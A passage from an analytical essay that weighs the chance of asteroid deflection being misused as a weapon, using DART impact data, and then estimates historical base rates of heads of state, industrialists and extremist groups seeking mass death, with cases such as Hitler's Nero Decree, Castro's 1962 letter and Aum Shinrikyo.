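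The attacker also needs a kind of shift that is harder to produce. A defender can speed the asteroid up or slow it down slightly so that it reaches the crossing point when the Earth is somewhere else, and the change in timing grows every year. Shifting the asteroid by 6,400 kilometres over ten years takes an average drift of 20 millimetres per second. Orbital motion roughly triples the drift that a push produces, so a push of about 7 millimetres per second would be enough. But the path of 1991 OA doesn't cross the Earth's, so the attacker has to move the path itself, and that shift doesn't keep growing with time. A rough calculation from the listed orbit gives a required change in velocity of the order of 100 metres per second, unless a planet's gravity helps. That is more than ten thousand times what the defender needs.

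A fuller catalogue would offer better candidates. Sagan and Ostro estimated that finding one and bringing it to the Earth would take a "few years", which Sagan shortened to "only a year" in *Pale Blue Dot*. The longer estimate fits their other numbers better, because if 100 known asteroids offer one good opportunity a century, 2,000 would offer one every five years. The true population is less than half of what they assumed, and at the same rate the 874 asteroids that NASA counts as discovered would offer one opportunity about every 11 years.

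The asteroid catalogue they were worried about is nearly complete, but it has not made opportunities for misuse as common as they feared. Still, a ruler who expected to stay in power for decades could wait 11 years for one. Pushing an asteroid onto a collision course is a greater obstacle than the wait.

### What NASA has actually moved

On 26 September 2022, NASA's DART spacecraft hit Dimorphos, a moon about 151 metres wide that circles the 730-metre asteroid Didymos. The 580-kilogram spacecraft was travelling at 6.1 kilometres per second, and the collision shortened the moon's orbit by about 33 minutes.

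Debris thrown off the surface did more of the pushing than the spacecraft did. Song, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DART ejecta reveal the recoil momentum budget of a kinetic impact*, rebuilt the debris cloud in a computer model and adjusted it until it matched images from a small companion craft and the Hubble Space Telescope. They found that Dimorphos received 2.13 times the momentum that DART brought with it, with an uncertainty of 0.19. They also estimated its density at about 1,435 kilograms per cubic metre. The change in its speed is then

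2.13 × 580 × 6,100 ÷ (2.6 × 10⁹ kg) = 2.9 millimetres per second,

or 2.7 on the slightly higher density that Makadia's team found.

The same push would change the speed of a solid asteroid 1 kilometre wide by about 5.5 millionths of a metre per second, some 500 times less. Deflecting such an asteroid away from the Earth with ten years' notice would take about 1,200 spacecraft like DART. Redirecting 1991 OA would take millions, which is why Sagan and Ostro considered only nuclear explosives. Nobody has tried those on an asteroid, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons in space.

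The nearest thing to a test on a large body is DART's effect on Dimorphos and Didymos together. Using radar and the times when the pair passed in front of stars, Makadia's team found that their speed around the Sun had changed by 11.7 millionths of a metre per second, or about 370 metres a year according to Scientific American's *NASA changed an asteroid’s orbital path around the sun*. Even with orbits amplifying the change, the pair would need nearly 6,000 years to drift by the radius of the Earth.

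DART also showed how hard it is to predict the result of a push, because it deflected Dimorphos more than models had forecast. Astronomy Now's *NASA’s spacecraft impact left stadium-sized crater in asteroid, ESA’s Hera reveals* (2026) describes the first close images from the European Space Agency's Hera probe, which show a crater almost as wide as Dimorphos. The moon, which used to keep one face towards Didymos, is now tumbling. Hundreds of boulders, ranging in size from a football to a washing machine, are moving around the two asteroids.

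Some of the debris also pushed the moon sideways. *High-Speed Boulders and the Debris Field in DART Ejecta* (2025) finds that 96% of the tracked boulders' momentum was directed south, which probably tilted the moon's orbit. Song and colleagues found that material leaving faster than 1 metre per second made up only 4% of the mass but supplied 71% of the extra push. The outcome therefore depends on a small part of the debris, and that part will differ from one asteroid to the next.

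Uncertainty about the size of the push hurts an attacker much more than a defender. Song and colleagues' uncertainty is about 9% of the total push, even after four years of studying the best-observed collision of its kind. A defender can allow for that error by pushing a little harder, but an attacker who got a shift of 4.5 million kilometres wrong by 9% would miss by 400,000 kilometres, more than the distance from the Earth to the Moon. Repeated small corrections could remove the error, but they require a spacecraft that stays with the asteroid for months or years and carries enough explosives for all of them.

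### Whether anyone would choose this weapon

Ruhl makes the same point about aim: a defender can send the asteroid anywhere except the Earth, while an attacker has one small target. He adds six other drawbacks of asteroids as weapons:

- They kill indiscriminately.
- Suitable ones are rarely available.
- Each one works only once.
- They are hard to hide.
- Another country with similar technology could push them off course again.
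- They take so long to arrive that the political situation may have changed by then.

He considers the last two especially important. Even an asteroid moving at about 107 kilometres per second, several times faster than most, would need more than 24 days to cover the average distance between Mars and the Earth.

These are good reasons for a general to prefer another weapon, but they matter much less for the people on Sagan's list. Someone who wants to kill everybody doesn't mind that the weapon is indiscriminate, doesn't need to use it twice, and isn't trying to win a negotiation. Ruhl partly accepts this. He says his weakest objection is that armies seldom seek the greatest possible damage, and notes that the Soviet Union developed biological weapons of doubtful military use.

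The American research organisation RAND examined the idea in *Space Weapons, Earth Wars*, which Founders Pledge quotes at length. RAND thought suitable asteroids would be easier to find than Ruhl does, and that an attacker could routinely find one by waiting "perhaps a month or two", although the attack itself would take at least months more. But RAND was considering impacts only as energetic as nuclear weapons of tens of kilotons to many megatons. A 10-megaton impact needs an asteroid only about 50 metres wide, and Sagan and Ostro's threshold is ten thousand times that energy. RAND concluded that such weapons might be "of only academic interest" to countries that already have nuclear arsenals.

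This does not follow for larger asteroids. Sagan and Ostro were worried because they knew of no other way for a small number of nuclear weapons to destroy global civilisation. If their figure for 1991 OA is right, 60 megatons of explosives could cause an impact that releases at least a hundred times that energy, and perhaps more than a thousand times. A government with a few dozen warheads cannot do that much damage by bombing cities.

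Ruhl's best objection is that anyone able to direct an asteroid at Earth could cause mass death more easily in another way, such as with contagious biological weapons. This applies to would-be mass murderers, generals and small nuclear powers. But if a ruler gives up on asteroids because a pathogen is easier, the chance of an asteroid attack falls while the chance of mass murder stays the same.

### Whether anyone would notice

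Sagan and Ostro conceded that an attack might be detected, because many countries would be watching 1991 OA as it approached in 2070 and a series of nuclear explosions could expose the attacker. But they doubted that everyone would share their orbital data, or that anyone would pay for instruments to watch for explosions 300 million kilometres away. Caleb Scharf adds in Nautilus that asteroid surveys concentrate on finding new objects and don't recheck those already catalogued.

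Hiding the explosions wouldn't hide the asteroid, however. If its velocity changed by 100 metres per second, it would be 60,000 kilometres from its predicted position within a week. Makadia's team measured a velocity change nearly ten million times smaller, although they knew which asteroid to look at. A survey that happened to find the displaced asteroid would probably report it as a new discovery, and astronomers would then calculate its chance of hitting the Earth, as they do for any other.

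Public catalogues also weaken Sagan's cover story about a secret mission to save the Earth. Astronomers in any country can now calculate whether a particular large asteroid is on a collision course, so the crew would have to be cut off from outside information for the whole mission. A totalitarian state might manage that for months, but several years would be harder.

Early detection helps only if the defenders have a deflection system of their own, and with one year's notice instead of ten, they need at least ten times the push. Building such systems in several countries would make an attack less likely to succeed, but it would also enable more governments to attempt one. Sagan wrote that knowing a rival may act first "hardly inhibits some madman intent on global catastrophe", so he did not expect a balance of power to deter such a person.

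In *Assessing the Risks of Dual-Use SSSB Deflection*, Ruhl also suggests that a terrorist group or rogue state without a space programme could get control of an asteroid by hacking into another country's deflection mission. This would matter most when a large asteroid was already heading for the Earth, which is extremely rare. Tests could happen more often, but a system built to give an asteroid a slight push would usually lack the power and guidance to make it hit the Earth. The hijacker would also have to keep control of the mission while its owners tried to regain it.

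### Deflections that go wrong

A failed deflection can kill people without anyone intending it. Suppose astronomers expect an asteroid to hit the Pacific, and a space agency tries to delay it so that it arrives after the Earth has moved out of the way. As the delay grows, the predicted point of impact moves along a line across the Earth's surface until the asteroid is on course to miss. If the push is too weak or the spacecraft breaks down halfway, the asteroid may hit a country that was never in danger. Scharf warns that such an error could start a conflict.

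A deflection that stopped short would be misuse only if the operator had ended the push early in order to destroy a populated country. Proving this either way might be difficult.

The risk of accident also comes mainly from asteroids of a different size. Impacts by objects over 140 metres wide are about thirty times as frequent as impacts by those over 1 kilometre, so most real deflections would involve asteroids that can devastate a region but not the world. Mining could lead to more attempts. The scheme that Sagan criticised would use the Earth's atmosphere to slow each asteroid into orbit, which leaves very little room for error. He thought it especially foolhardy for metallic asteroids wider than tens of metres.

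### How settling space would change the danger

Daniel Deudney, who compared private asteroid-moving to a private hydrogen bomb, argues in his book *Dark Skies* (2020) that asteroid attacks are "more plausible after successful colonization than among Earth-bound states". Founders Pledge sets out his reasons. Moving asteroids would be an ordinary industrial skill in a settled Solar System, so the equipment would be common and using it would attract little attention. Settlers on Mars would be closer to the main asteroid belt and would not have to live with an impact's effects on Earth's climate, which are one of the strongest reasons for a government on Earth to hold back.

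Ruhl replies that aiming an asteroid would still be harder than deflecting one, and that a society with so much energy would have faster weapons, such as powerful beams. He also doubts that settlers would see the whole Earth as an enemy, since they might keep their ties to particular countries. His first two points are persuasive about wars between governments but less so about a single operator, because a mining company that routinely moves kilometre-size asteroids would already have solved the problems of power and guidance that make an attack so difficult now. The number of people able to attempt an attack would then depend on how the industry was run.

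### What this does to the probability

No one has this capability today, so the number of holders, *E*, is zero, and the chance of misuse in any year is zero while that remains true. Sagan and Ostro were comparing natural impacts with a future system, and their second premise makes that system seem easier to reach than it is. A defence against the asteroids most likely to hit the Earth would not provide this capability, because a 1-kilometre asteroid has more than 350 times the mass of a 140-metre one. A nuclear system able to stop a kilometre-size asteroid at short notice would come much closer, and the weapons scientists at Los Alamos had that sort of system in mind.

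Someone who controlled a deflection system would still need a suitable asteroid, years of uninterrupted control, a loyal crew and no effective response from other countries to use it as a weapon. Each requirement makes success less likely, though nobody has the data to say by how much. The chance of a natural impact by an asteroid 1 to 10 kilometres wide is only about 1 in 12 million per year, so even a small chance of misuse could exceed it.

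Most of these obstacles apply only to asteroids. An attacker using a contagious pathogen would not need a rocket or an orbital alignment. The pathogen could spread widely before anyone detected the attack, and a second country could not reverse its spread as it might redirect an asteroid.

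## What history shows about heads of state and industrialists

An asteroid, a pathogen or a nuclear arsenal poses the danger Sagan feared only if the person in charge of it wants mass death. Sagan and Ostro named only Hitler and Stalin as evidence that such people reach power. Political scientists have since listed almost everyone who has run a country from 1875 onward, and most of the mass killings after the Second World War, so we can estimate how often leaders have carried out mass killings. That rate measures what leaders did with soldiers, police and hunger. Hardly any of them had a planetary-scale capability, so the rate is much weaker evidence of what they would have done with one.

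### How often leaders start mass killings

The denominator is the time that leaders have spent in power. *Introducing Archigos*, by Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza, identifies the person who actually governed each of 188 countries between 1875 and 2004, even if someone else held the title. Rafael Trujillo, for example, gave up the presidency of the Dominican Republic from 1938 to 1942 but kept running the country. The list has 3,025 spells in power averaging 1,523 days each, or about 12,600 leader-years in total.

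Counting calendar years overstates how long leaders held office. The function *create_leaderyears()* in the statistics package peacesciencer returns 17,686 leader-years from a later version of the list, but it counts five years for Jimmy Carter's four-year term because he left office in January 1981. On average, a spell in office touches about one more calendar year than its true length. The *archigos dataset* (2025) has 3,409 spells, so subtracting one year for each gives a total of about 14,300.

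For the numerator, Kim (2016), in *Revolutionary Leaders and Mass Killing*, used a list of genocides and politicides. A politicide is the mass killing of a group for its politics instead of its ethnicity or religion. Governments started 41 of these in 6,417 country-years between 1955 and 2004. A country has one effective leader at a time, so a country-year is close to a leader-year, and the rate is

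41 ÷ 6,417 = 0.64% a year, or about 1 in 160.

Kim left out years in which a mass killing was already under way, so the figure is the chance of starting one. The period studied also excludes the Holocaust and Stalin's purges.

The numerator depends on definitions. Butcher, Goldsmith and colleagues (2020), in *Introducing the Targeted Mass Killing Dataset*, found 72 genocides and politicides between 1955 and 2017, compared with 44 in the older list that Kim used. They included killings by rebel groups, and attempts that outsiders may have stopped. They also classified some wars differently. For example, the older list treats the whole Sudanese civil war of 1956 to 1972 as one genocide, but they found good evidence of group targeting only in two massacres in 1965. They found 201 episodes between 1946 and 2017 when they counted every campaign that killed at least 25 members of a targeted group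 in a year.

*Countries at Risk for Mass Killings 2019-2020*, from the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's Early Warning Project, reports that a new mass killing begins in just over 1% of countries each year. The project's threshold for a state-led mass killing is 1,000 civilian deaths within a year. The different lists therefore agree fairly well, and the chance that a given leader starts a mass killing in a typical year is around 1%.

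### How the rate falls as the test gets stricter

Most of these leaders wanted something from the people they left alive. Butcher and colleagues think that most perpetrators have a political goal, such as driving a group out or frightening it into submission, and note that even the Nazis failed to destroy a whole people. Some killers stop when killing no longer helps them. Tufts University's *Introducing the case studies* sorts the endings of atrocities into three types. In one, a "strategic shift", the perpetrators keep their power and their goals but pursue them by other means, which someone who wants everyone dead has no reason to do.

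Raising the death threshold lowers the rate only a little. Conley and Hazlett (2021), in *How very massive atrocities end*, found 43 atrocities since 1945 that killed at least 50,000 civilians. The world had about 70 independent states in 1946 and about 195 in 2017, which gives roughly 10,000 country-years and a rate of about 1 in 230 per country per year.

The rate falls much further if leaders are judged by the share of their own country's population that died. The clearest case since 1945 is Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge, the communist movement that ruled from 1975 to 1979. Tufts University cites an estimate by the historian Ben Kiernan that 1.67 million people, or 21% of the population, died through execution, starvation, overwork and disease. Rwanda in 1994 is a borderline second case, with perhaps a tenth of the population killed. Even the Khmer Rouge meant to build an agrarian communist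 state for the survivors to live in.

| Test | Known cases | Years of rule | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign killing 25 or more of a targeted group | 201 | About 10,000 | 1 in 50 |
| Genocide or politicide (Butcher and colleagues) | 85 | About 10,000 | 1 in 120 |
| Genocide or politicide (Kim) | 41 | 6,417 | 1 in 160 |
| At least 50,000 civilian deaths | 43 | About 10,000 | 1 in 230 |
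| Death of a tenth or more of the country's own people | 1 or 2 | About 10,000 | 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Order to destroy what the leader's own nation needs to live | 1 (Hitler) | 12,600 | 1 in 12,600 |
| Attempt to kill everyone | None | 12,600 | Unknown |

The top two rows and the fourth include some killings by rebels, so they slightly overstate the rate for governments. The lower rows are uncertain because a single case in 12,600 leader-years is consistent, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true rate anywhere between 1 in 2,300 and 1 in 500,000. Nobody has checked all 3,025 spells in office for orders like Hitler's, so there may be more.

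The last row matters most for Sagan's argument, but it contains almost no information. A leader in 1900 who secretly wanted to kill everyone had no way to try, so he would look the same in the data as a leader who had no such wish.

### Events that killed 1% of humanity

Another approach counts disasters regardless of who was responsible. In *Base Rates for Catastrophe*, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt compiled wars, famines, epidemics, forced labour and natural disasters, and looked for events that killed at least 1% of the world's population in under a decade. He found 11 since 1500, a rate of about 2% a year. Six were famines, three were epidemics and two were the World Wars.

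No event on his list since 1500 killed 10% of humanity. His figure for that threshold, 0.2% a year, comes from a curve based on events that killed at least 1%. Their frequency was roughly proportional to 1/*r*, where *r* is the share of humanity that died, so a disaster ten times as deadly should be a tenth as common. The only two events on the whole list above 10% are the Plague of Justinian in the sixth century (15%) and the Black Death in the fourteenth (27%). Two in about 2,000 years is 0.1% a year, which is close enough to the curve's 0.2% given how little anyone knows about ancient death tolls.

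Both were outbreaks of plague, however, and the deadliest war on the list, the An Lushan Rebellion in eighth-century China, killed under 5%. The curve is therefore a poor guide to how often a person might deliberately kill a tenth of humanity. A single leader's decisions were central to only one of the 11 events since 1500, the Second World War, which Hitler started for conquest and which killed 3.1%.

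The categories also obscure much of the human responsibility for these catastrophes. Steinhardt notes that bad government policy caused or worsened many famines, and he left out genocides because most took place during wars he had already counted. Mao's Great Leap Forward led to the famine of 1959 to 1961, which falls below 1% on Steinhardt's figures. He also warns that the apparent rise in catastrophes in the 1500s and 1900s probably reflects better records.

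### Hitler's orders to destroy Paris and Germany

Hitler twice ordered large-scale destruction that his own officials wouldn't carry out. In August 1944, as Allied troops approached Paris, he told the city's commander, General Dietrich von Choltitz, that Paris must be reduced to rubble before the enemy took it. Choltitz's men laid some explosives, but he negotiated a truce with the Resistance and surrendered on 25 August with the city nearly intact.

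Choltitz later said that he had saved Paris because he realised Hitler was mad. Historians give him less credit, since he had few troops, very little time and an uprising in the streets. He also did not oppose mass murder. While he was in captivity, British microphones picked up his remark that the worst task he had ever carried out was the liquidation of the Jews, and that he had carried it out thoroughly.

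The second order applied to Germany itself. By March 1945 American troops had crossed the Rhine and the last German offensive had failed in Hungary. On 18 March Albert Speer, the armaments minister, gave Hitler a memorandum. The National WWII Museum's *Sealing the Third Reich's Downfall* recounts that Speer expected the economy to last four to eight more weeks and urged Hitler to concentrate on keeping the population alive. The next day Hitler ordered the destruction of all transport, communications, industry and supplies in Germany that the enemy might use.

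*Hitler's "Scorched Earth" Decree (Nero Decree)*, in GHDI's collection of historical documents, presents the destruction as a military measure to slow the enemy's advance. It doesn't call for killing Germans, although wrecking the railways and food supplies of a country already short of both would have killed a great many. The evidence that Hitler wanted this is in a letter from Speer dated 29 March. According to Speer, Hitler had told him that if the war was lost the nation would be lost too, that there was no need to preserve even what people needed for the most primitive existence, and that the survivors would be the inferior ones anyway.

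Speer is not an ideal witness, because the letter became an exhibit in his defence at Nuremberg, where he had every reason to show that he had stood up to Hitler. But the remarks fit Hitler's belief that weak nations deserve to perish, and most historians accept that he said something of the kind. If he did, Hitler is the best example of a head of state who was willing to see his own people die once they had failed him. He did not propose to kill everyone, though, since on Speer's account he thought the future belonged to the stronger nation in the east.

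Hitler made the Gauleiters, the Nazi Party's regional chiefs, responsible for industry and supplies, and the army responsible for military sites. By the end of March, Speer had persuaded him to put the armaments ministry in charge of carrying out the order, even though Hitler could see that Speer would probably obstruct it. Speer did obstruct it, with help from army officers and civil servants. The historian Ian Kershaw, quoted by The National WWII Museum, calls this the first obvious sign that Hitler's authority was beginning to fail.

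Subordinates do not reliably stop a murderous leader, though. Speer had used slave labour on a huge scale, and the German state had killed millions of Jews, Soviet prisoners and others without comparable obstruction. Officials resisted when the orders threatened their own families and the man giving them was plainly about to lose power. A leader who is secure, or who can present the victims as enemies, can expect more obedience. Experiments on obedience separately test how far ordinary people go along with such orders.

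The order also suggests a narrower reference class than all leaders: leaders who are about to lose everything. In Goemans and colleagues' data, 577 leaders lost power irregularly, mostly through coups and revolts. Other states deposed 72 more, and five, including Hitler, killed themselves in office. One known order of national destruction among these 654 leaders is a much higher rate than one in 12,600 leader-years, and it is probably still too low because many coups end before the leader can order anything. These leaders also have little to lose, since only about a fifth of those who fell irregularly escaped exile, prison and death in the following year.

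### Castro's letter to Khrushchev

In a letter dated 26 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, Fidel Castro told the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that he expected an American attack within one to three days. He thought air strikes were most likely. But if the Americans invaded to occupy Cuba, he argued, the Soviet Union must not give them the chance to launch a nuclear first strike, and that would be the moment to remove the danger for ever, however terrible the solution.

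Khrushchev read this as a proposal to strike first, and replied that a first strike would have started a thermonuclear world war in which Cuba would have burned. Castro objected that he had asked only for a response once an invasion had begun, not for a surprise attack in the middle of the crisis. He added that Cubans had understood they would be annihilated in a nuclear war and had not asked for the missiles to be withdrawn. In 1992 he told Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary during the crisis, that he would have recommended using nuclear weapons and had expected Cuba to disappear. By 2010 he thought his advice had not been worth it.

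This case is clearer than Hitler's in one way, because Castro's own letters establish that he was ready to lose his whole country, and many millions of people elsewhere, for a cause he thought justified it. But he wanted this war only if Cuba was invaded. Most accounts describe him as sane, popular and committed to improving Cubans' lives, so someone looking only for madmen would have missed him.

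The letter also shows why it matters who controls the weapon. Soviet forces controlled the warheads in Cuba, so Castro could only ask Khrushchev to launch. If Castro had had his own arsenal, he could have launched during the crisis without Khrushchev's agreement.

### The nuclear record

Nuclear weapons are the closest thing to a planetary-scale capability that heads of state have held. Ten states have built them, and nine still have them.

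| State | Counted from | Years to the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | 81 |
| Soviet Union, then Russia | 1949 | 77 |
| United Kingdom | 1952 | 74 |
| France | 1960 | 66 |
| China | 1964 | 62 |
| Israel | About 1967 | 59 |
| India | 1998 | 28 |
| Pakistan | 1998 | 28 |
| North Korea | 2006 | 20 |
| South Africa | About 1980 to 1990 | 10 |
| **Total** | | **505** |

The total rises to about 540 if India's count begins with its first nuclear test in 1974 and Pakistan's in the late 1980s. No state has used the weapons to end civilisation in that time. They were used in war only in 1945, when Harry Truman's government bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki and killed between 100,000 and 200,000 people.

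When an event has never happened, statisticians often use the "rule of three" to set an upper limit on its rate. If the chance each year is *p*, the chance of getting through *n* years without the event is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The limit is the value of *p* at which so long a run of luck would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

For 505 state-years, the upper limit is 3 ÷ 505, or about 0.6% a year for each state. A higher rate would probably have produced a catastrophe by now.

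A limit of 0.6% is not very reassuring, because nine states with that rate would have a combined chance of about 5% a year, which makes a catastrophe nearly certain within a century. The rule also gives no lower limit, because a rate of zero would produce the same record of no catastrophes. On experience alone, it would take about 360 million peaceful state-years to lower the limit to the point where ten holders would be no more dangerous than asteroids. For the bottom row of the earlier table, the rule gives a limit of 1 in 4,200, which is open to the same objection that those leaders lacked the means.

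Many of the 505 years should not count towards the test. North Korea has dozens of warheads, and South Africa had six. The United States had thousands by the mid-1950s and the Soviet Union by the early 1960s. If only arsenals of that size could end civilisation, the record shrinks to about 135 state-years and the limit rises to 2.2%. Some climate modellers think a war with about a hundred warheads could cause famine on several continents, in which case some of the smaller arsenals would count too.

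The years are not independent trials, either, because the same few leaders and the same fear of retaliation account for long stretches of them. The people on Sagan's list might not share that fear. Survivorship bias also affects this record, as it does the record of natural extinctions.

The most relevant years are those in which a mass murderer had nuclear weapons. Stalin had them from 1949 until his death in 1953, and Mao from 1964 until his death in 1976, about 16 years in total. Neither used them. This counts against the idea that someone like Stalin would naturally use a terrible weapon on everyone, but neither man had more than a couple of hundred warheads, and both faced a much stronger enemy. The record is also short. By the rule of three, no uses in 16 years is still consistent with a rate of almost 20% a year.

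### What kind of person gains power

Psychiatrists have tried to assess leaders from biographies, a shaky method but the only one available for most of them. In 2006, Jonathan Davidson and two colleagues at Duke University reviewed the first 37 American presidents and concluded that 18, including Abraham Lincoln, had probably had a psychiatric disorder at some point, ten of them while in office. This finding has little bearing on misuse, because depression, the most common disorder, doesn't make people want to kill strangers.

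Research on psychopathy is more relevant. In 2012, Scott Lilienfeld and colleagues asked 121 experts to rate the personalities of 42 US presidents. Presidents who scored higher on fearless dominance, the bold and socially confident side of psychopathy, tended to be rated as better leaders. Impulsive and antisocial traits were not linked to better ratings, but they were linked to misconduct. So boldness may help a politician, but the more dangerous impulsive and antisocial traits seem to be a handicap in a democracy.

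Dictatorships may be different. In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020), David Althaus and Tobias Baumann argue that Hitler, Stalin and Mao combined high levels of narcissism, psychopathy, Machiavellianism and sadism, and that people with these traits are more eager for power and more willing to do what it takes to get it. They suggest developing tests for malevolence that candidates can't fake. Their argument is plausible where leaders rise by betraying and killing rivals. But they start from three of the worst rulers of the twentieth century and work back to their personalities, which doesn't show how many equally malevolent rulers killed hardly anyone.

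A malevolent person also doesn't necessarily want everyone dead. Narcissists need admirers and sadists need victims, so both would lose a great deal in a world without people. But Hitler's order suggests that a narcissist might still come to want everyone dead if he decided that his admirers had let him down.

The evidence on fanaticism is better, because researchers have compared leaders who killed with leaders who didn't. Kim separated leaders who had come to power by revolution from those who took office by the normal rules and those who seized it in some other way, such as a coup. Genocides and politicides began at these rates:

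- about 2 per 100 years under revolutionary leaders
- 0.8 per 100 years under other leaders who took power irregularly
- 0.3 per 100 years under leaders who took office normally

Revolutionary leaders accounted for 13% of the country-years and 18 of the 41 killings. There were 85 such leaders, so as many as one in five may have started one of the killings.

Kim attributes the raised risk to revolutions selecting people who believe in remaking society, tolerate enormous risks and have seen violence work. Revolutionary leaders also tend to command loyal, disciplined organisations, so they have less to fear from subordinates like Speer. The risk was still raised ten to twenty-five years into a leader's rule, well after the chaos that followed the revolution. Only revolutionaries with an exclusionary ideology, meaning one that justifies persecuting or eliminating whole categories of people, had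 a clearly higher risk than other leaders. About half held such an ideology.

Revolutionary leaders are also hard to remove. About 40% lost power within five years, compared with 70% of other leaders. That matters because an asteroid would take years to prepare as a weapon.

The pattern held when Kim controlled for armed conflict, income and type of government. Controlling for conflict matters because revolutions often grow out of wars, which also make genocide more likely. It is less clear whether the pattern holds in the countries most able to build a planetary-scale capability. Butcher and colleagues found that governments of richer countries were less likely to start targeted mass killings, although Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union, both industrial states, did so.

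Fanatics of this kind still mean to save some group of people. Nuon Chea, the second in command of the Khmer Rouge, said that "our project was to transform the nature of society". An ideology that sacrifices some people for others could lead to misuse if its followers expected to survive, perhaps protected by a vaccine or a shelter, or if they thought, like Castro, that the cause was worth sacrificing their country for. The belief that nobody should survive is much rarer, and no head of state is known to have held it.

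### Industrialists

The record for industrialists is harder to assemble because nobody keeps a list of private owners who have killed people on purpose. The closest cases come from companies that acted as governments. In 1621 Jan Pieterszoon Coen, the Dutch East India Company's governor-general, conquered the Banda Islands to secure a monopoly on nutmeg. His forces killed, starved, enslaved or drove out nearly all of the roughly 15,000 inhabitants. A business deliberately destroyed a people, although Coen was an employee and the Dutch state had given the company the right to wage war.

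Julio César Arana is closer to the modern idea of an industrialist. His rubber company controlled the Putumayo region of the Amazon in the early twentieth century, and its armed overseers enslaved, tortured and murdered Indigenous people. Perhaps 30,000 died. No government directed the overseers. Arana never went to prison and later became a Peruvian senator. King Leopold II of Belgium ran the Congo Free State as his personal property from 1885 to 1908, and millions may have died there, but he was a king with an army. Both men wanted rubber, and they accepted the deaths or used them to force people to work.

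Most of the other deaths blamed on industrialists fall outside the definition of misuse. Negligence caused the 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, which killed thousands. The Bengal famine of 1770 killed 1.2% of humanity by Steinhardt's figures. It began with a drought, and the British East India Company made it worse by continuing to collect taxes.

Other company owners helped a state to kill. Bruno Tesch's firm supplied Zyklon B, the poison used in the gas chambers, and a British court sentenced him to death in 1946. Yevgeny Prigozhin owned Wagner, a mercenary company whose fighters took part in massacres in Africa, but the Russian state paid for the company, and he died two months after turning it against Moscow.

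We can estimate a crude rate for the very rich. *Forbes* magazine's lists of billionaires since 1987 cover roughly 40,000 person-years, and there is no known case of anyone on them using private means to kill thousands of people deliberately. The closest case is Pablo Escobar, the Colombian drug trafficker, whose cartel blew up an airliner in 1989 and killed 110 people in a failed attempt to kill one politician. With no cases in 40,000 person-years, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1 in 13,000 per person per year. With some 3,000 billionaires alive today, that limit would still allow one such mass killing every four or five years.

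Ruthless personalities may be somewhat more common in business than elsewhere. In a 2010 study, Paul Babiak, Craig Neumann and Robert Hare assessed 203 corporate managers and found that about 4% reached the usual threshold for psychopathy, compared with roughly 1% of the public. That 4% is only about eight people, so the estimate is imprecise, and most psychopaths never kill anyone.

What has changed since Sagan and Ostro wrote is how much private owners control:

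- **Launch and satellites.** SpaceX, which Elon Musk controls, launches most of the world's satellites and owns most of those now working. In 2022 Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend Starlink, its internet service, to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet, so one owner's decision affected the course of a war.
- **Frontier AI.** Private companies build the most capable systems. Some have boards that can overrule the chief executive, but Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta.
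- **Stratospheric aerosols.** Start-ups such as Make Sunsets and Stardust want to cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Make Sunsets has released sulphur dioxide from balloons by the kilogram, while the eruption of Pinatubo in 1991 released about 15 million tonnes and cooled the world by roughly half a degree for a year or so.

None of these yet gives a private individual or company the power to affect the whole planet. A rocket company could launch an asteroid-deflection mission, but it would still need nuclear explosives. An aerosol fleet big enough to damage harvests worldwide would be visible to every government with radar.

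An owner also has less control over subordinates than a dictator does. Employees can resign, talk to a journalist or call the police, and a company in a functioning state can't kill them for it. That check depends on the owner needing many people, so an AI system that could do the work of a large technical staff would weaken it, for a head of state as well as for an industrialist.

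## Case studies of groups and individuals who sought mass death

Heads of state and company owners already have staff. Anyone else who wants to cause mass death must recruit people, work alone, or find a job that gives them access to dangerous equipment. Researchers have found few people outside government who wanted to kill without limit. The best funded of them belonged to the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed at least 27 people.

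### Who would want everyone dead

The philosopher Émile Torres has asked what kind of agent would press a button that destroyed the world. Torres (2016), in *Agential Risks*, lists five:

- superintelligent machines
- "idiosyncratic actors", who have a private grievance
- ecoterrorists
- religious terrorists
- rogue states

To cause extinction on purpose, a person would have to want everyone else dead and be prepared to die. Most terrorists and governments want neither, because they hope to rule, free or convert living people. *Who would destroy the world?* (Torres, 2016) points out that the Irish Republican Army could not have reclaimed Northern Ireland by annihilating humanity. The article also considers negative utilitarians, who think the aim of morality is to minimise suffering. The philosopher R. N. Smart objected in 1958 that this view seems to favour destroying humanity, since nobody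 would be left to suffer.

The idiosyncratic actors with real victims had much smaller targets. Eric Harris and Dylan Klebold killed 12 students and a teacher at Columbine High School in 1999, and Torres thinks they would have pressed the button if they had had one. Harris wrote in his journal that nobody should survive, but the two attacked their own school, where their largest bombs failed. Torres's other example, Marvin Heemeyer, wrecked buildings in a Colorado town in 2004 over a zoning dispute and killed only himself.

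Environmental extremists have mostly written about mass death rather than attempted it. A manifesto by the Gaia Liberation Front calls humanity a virus, and in 1989 a contributor to the *Earth First! Journal* asked for research on a disease that would kill only people. There is no sign that anyone acted on either text. The extremists who did act had less extreme aims. Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, killed three people between 1978 and 1995 because he wanted to end industrial civilisation. James Lee, who took hostages at the Discovery Channel's offices in 2010, wanted people to stop having children. Police shot him before he hurt anyone.

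Torres knew of no notable group that wanted both its own death and everyone else's. Among religious groups, 39 members of Heaven's Gate killed themselves in 1997 but harmed no one else, while Aum wanted a world war and expected to survive it. *Agential Risks* puts Islamic State among movements that wanted nearly everyone dead, because the group thought it was starting the last battles before the Day of Judgment. Four months later, Torres argued that destroying the world would defeat the group's aim of ruling the Middle East. The later reading fits better, since Islamic State collected taxes and ran courts.

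Willingness to die matters only for extinction. Most people would survive the catastrophe that Sagan and Ostro had in mind, so someone who expected to be among the survivors might want to cause it. Torres (2023), in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, allows for this by sorting people by their goal instead of their motive. The known cases fit the four goals roughly as follows:

| Goal | Who held it | How far they got |
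|---|---|---|
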